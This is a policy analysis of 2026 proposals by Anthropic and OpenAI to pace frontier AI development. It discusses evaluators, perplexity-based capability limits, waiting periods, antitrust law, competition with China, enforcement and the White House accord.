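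Starting with evaluators is sensible, since no agreement on pace can work until companies can check on each other. But evaluators can reassure rivals only if they are allowed to report what they find, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its October study. Around the time of the essay, Anthropic also decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. A company can replace evaluators it chose itself more easily than a government inspector with legal powers.

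### OpenAI's shared limits and Anthropic's speed limit

In November, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI wants developers to share rules but keep competing, because it sees commercial competition as a way to drive progress and prevent power from becoming too concentrated.

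OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is pretraining loss on a different scale. A perplexity of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity that no developer could go below until it had demonstrated its safeguards.

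A single number is convenient for an agreement, but companies would have to measure it the same way. OpenAI measured its published figures on its own code, which rivals do not have. An independent body could test every company's models on a secret collection of text. Even then, a company could stay within the cap and make its model far better at hacking or AI research through reinforcement learning, which the measure does not cover.

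Constantin points out that OpenAI did not propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what would bind OpenAI today, but the proposal has more value as a basis for negotiation, because requiring developers to demonstrate safeguards before each step would put the burden of proof on them.

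Anthropic's proposal of the same day includes more numbers. The law Amodei wants would limit the speed at which AI is used to improve AI. According to Parekh, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and is moving its next pretraining run from November to January.

The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits the competitive argument well. Anthropic thinks the longer wait is right for the industry but will accept only about a fifth of it alone. It may also be using the shorter wait to learn how such a rule works in practice. Still, it has accepted some delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which its own safety policy doesn't require.

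### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

In the United States, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. If two AI companies agreed not to release stronger models before March, their agreement could fall under this restriction, and customers could end up paying more for older products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require government support.

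Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, reject the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse". They want a different structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss release dates can easily discuss prices and customers too. But that doesn't make every joint safety measure a pretext. Companies can probably share incident reports and test methods with much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates would carry.

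The legal problem is smaller if a government sets the limit, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other. Congress could instead exempt only published safety agreements that a regulator had approved in advance, and let the exemption expire after a year or two.

### Would China overtake the United States?

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by accusing American organisations of "fearmongering", and China said it had no plans to slow down. If American companies slowed and Chinese ones did not, the United States could be the developer that gets 0 in the model. An authoritarian government would also have the most capable AI, which Amodei considers unacceptable.

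Some writers think the American lead is large enough to make this unlikely. *America First* claims that no other country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore control the pace of AI progress alone. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one and growing. On this view, safety rules that slightly delayed American companies would hardly affect the outcome.

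The reply works better for a short delay than for a long one. If the best Chinese models are three months behind the best American ones, the United States would still be ahead after a six-week delay. It would lose its lead during the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless a chip shortage held Chinese companies back or they could not keep improving without American models to learn from. This is why Amodei combines his proposal with continued controls on exports to China.

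Chinese officials may also have reasons to want some coordination. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information. A government that fears losing control of AI at home has a reason to talk with a rival that shares the fear, even if it won't accept a slowdown that would leave it permanently behind.

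### Who gains, and who would enforce it?

A slowdown could benefit the companies that propose it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf concludes that the public cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

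The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't fully explain the support for the essay, because OpenAI and xAI supported it too, although Karpf thinks Anthropic was beating OpenAI. A company is also more likely to keep a promise that serves its interests. But if Anthropic fell behind, its interests would change and it would have a reason to abandon the slowdown. Governments can reduce the advantage to incumbents by applying expensive requirements, such as paying for a team of resident evaluators, only to developers of the most capable models.

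Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a stronger objection about enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them, whereas an evaluator such as METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

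The model supports him. The expected fine is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so evaluators who raise that chance achieve little if the penalty is zero. In practice the penalty would be slightly above zero, because a damaging report could drive away customers or staff or, once the company's shares are listed, lead investors to sue. These consequences may be enough to enforce a wait of 14 days, but they are unlikely to be enough when a company believes that breaking the rule would put it permanently ahead. Amodei seems to accept this, since he asks for legislation in his November proposal.

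### How governments have responded

The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, but its published terms emphasise how companies should police themselves, not how quickly they should proceed.

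Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated it as evidence that companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for stronger measures by mentioning possible future "laws or regulations". For now, the accord makes it more likely that somebody will notice a dangerous practice, but it adds no legal penalty for it.

Other governments have mostly talked. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. King Charles III was expected to bring together AI executives and British officials to discuss principles for responsible development. The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would let each government warn the other about an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, and it could become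 a first step towards checking more ambitious promises, but it would not itself slow AI development.

An American law may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Parekh (2026) discusses in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. But Trump has vowed not to "stifle" AI and could veto a bill he disliked. The companies' support for regulation will be easier to judge once Congress has to choose the length of a waiting period and the size of a fine.
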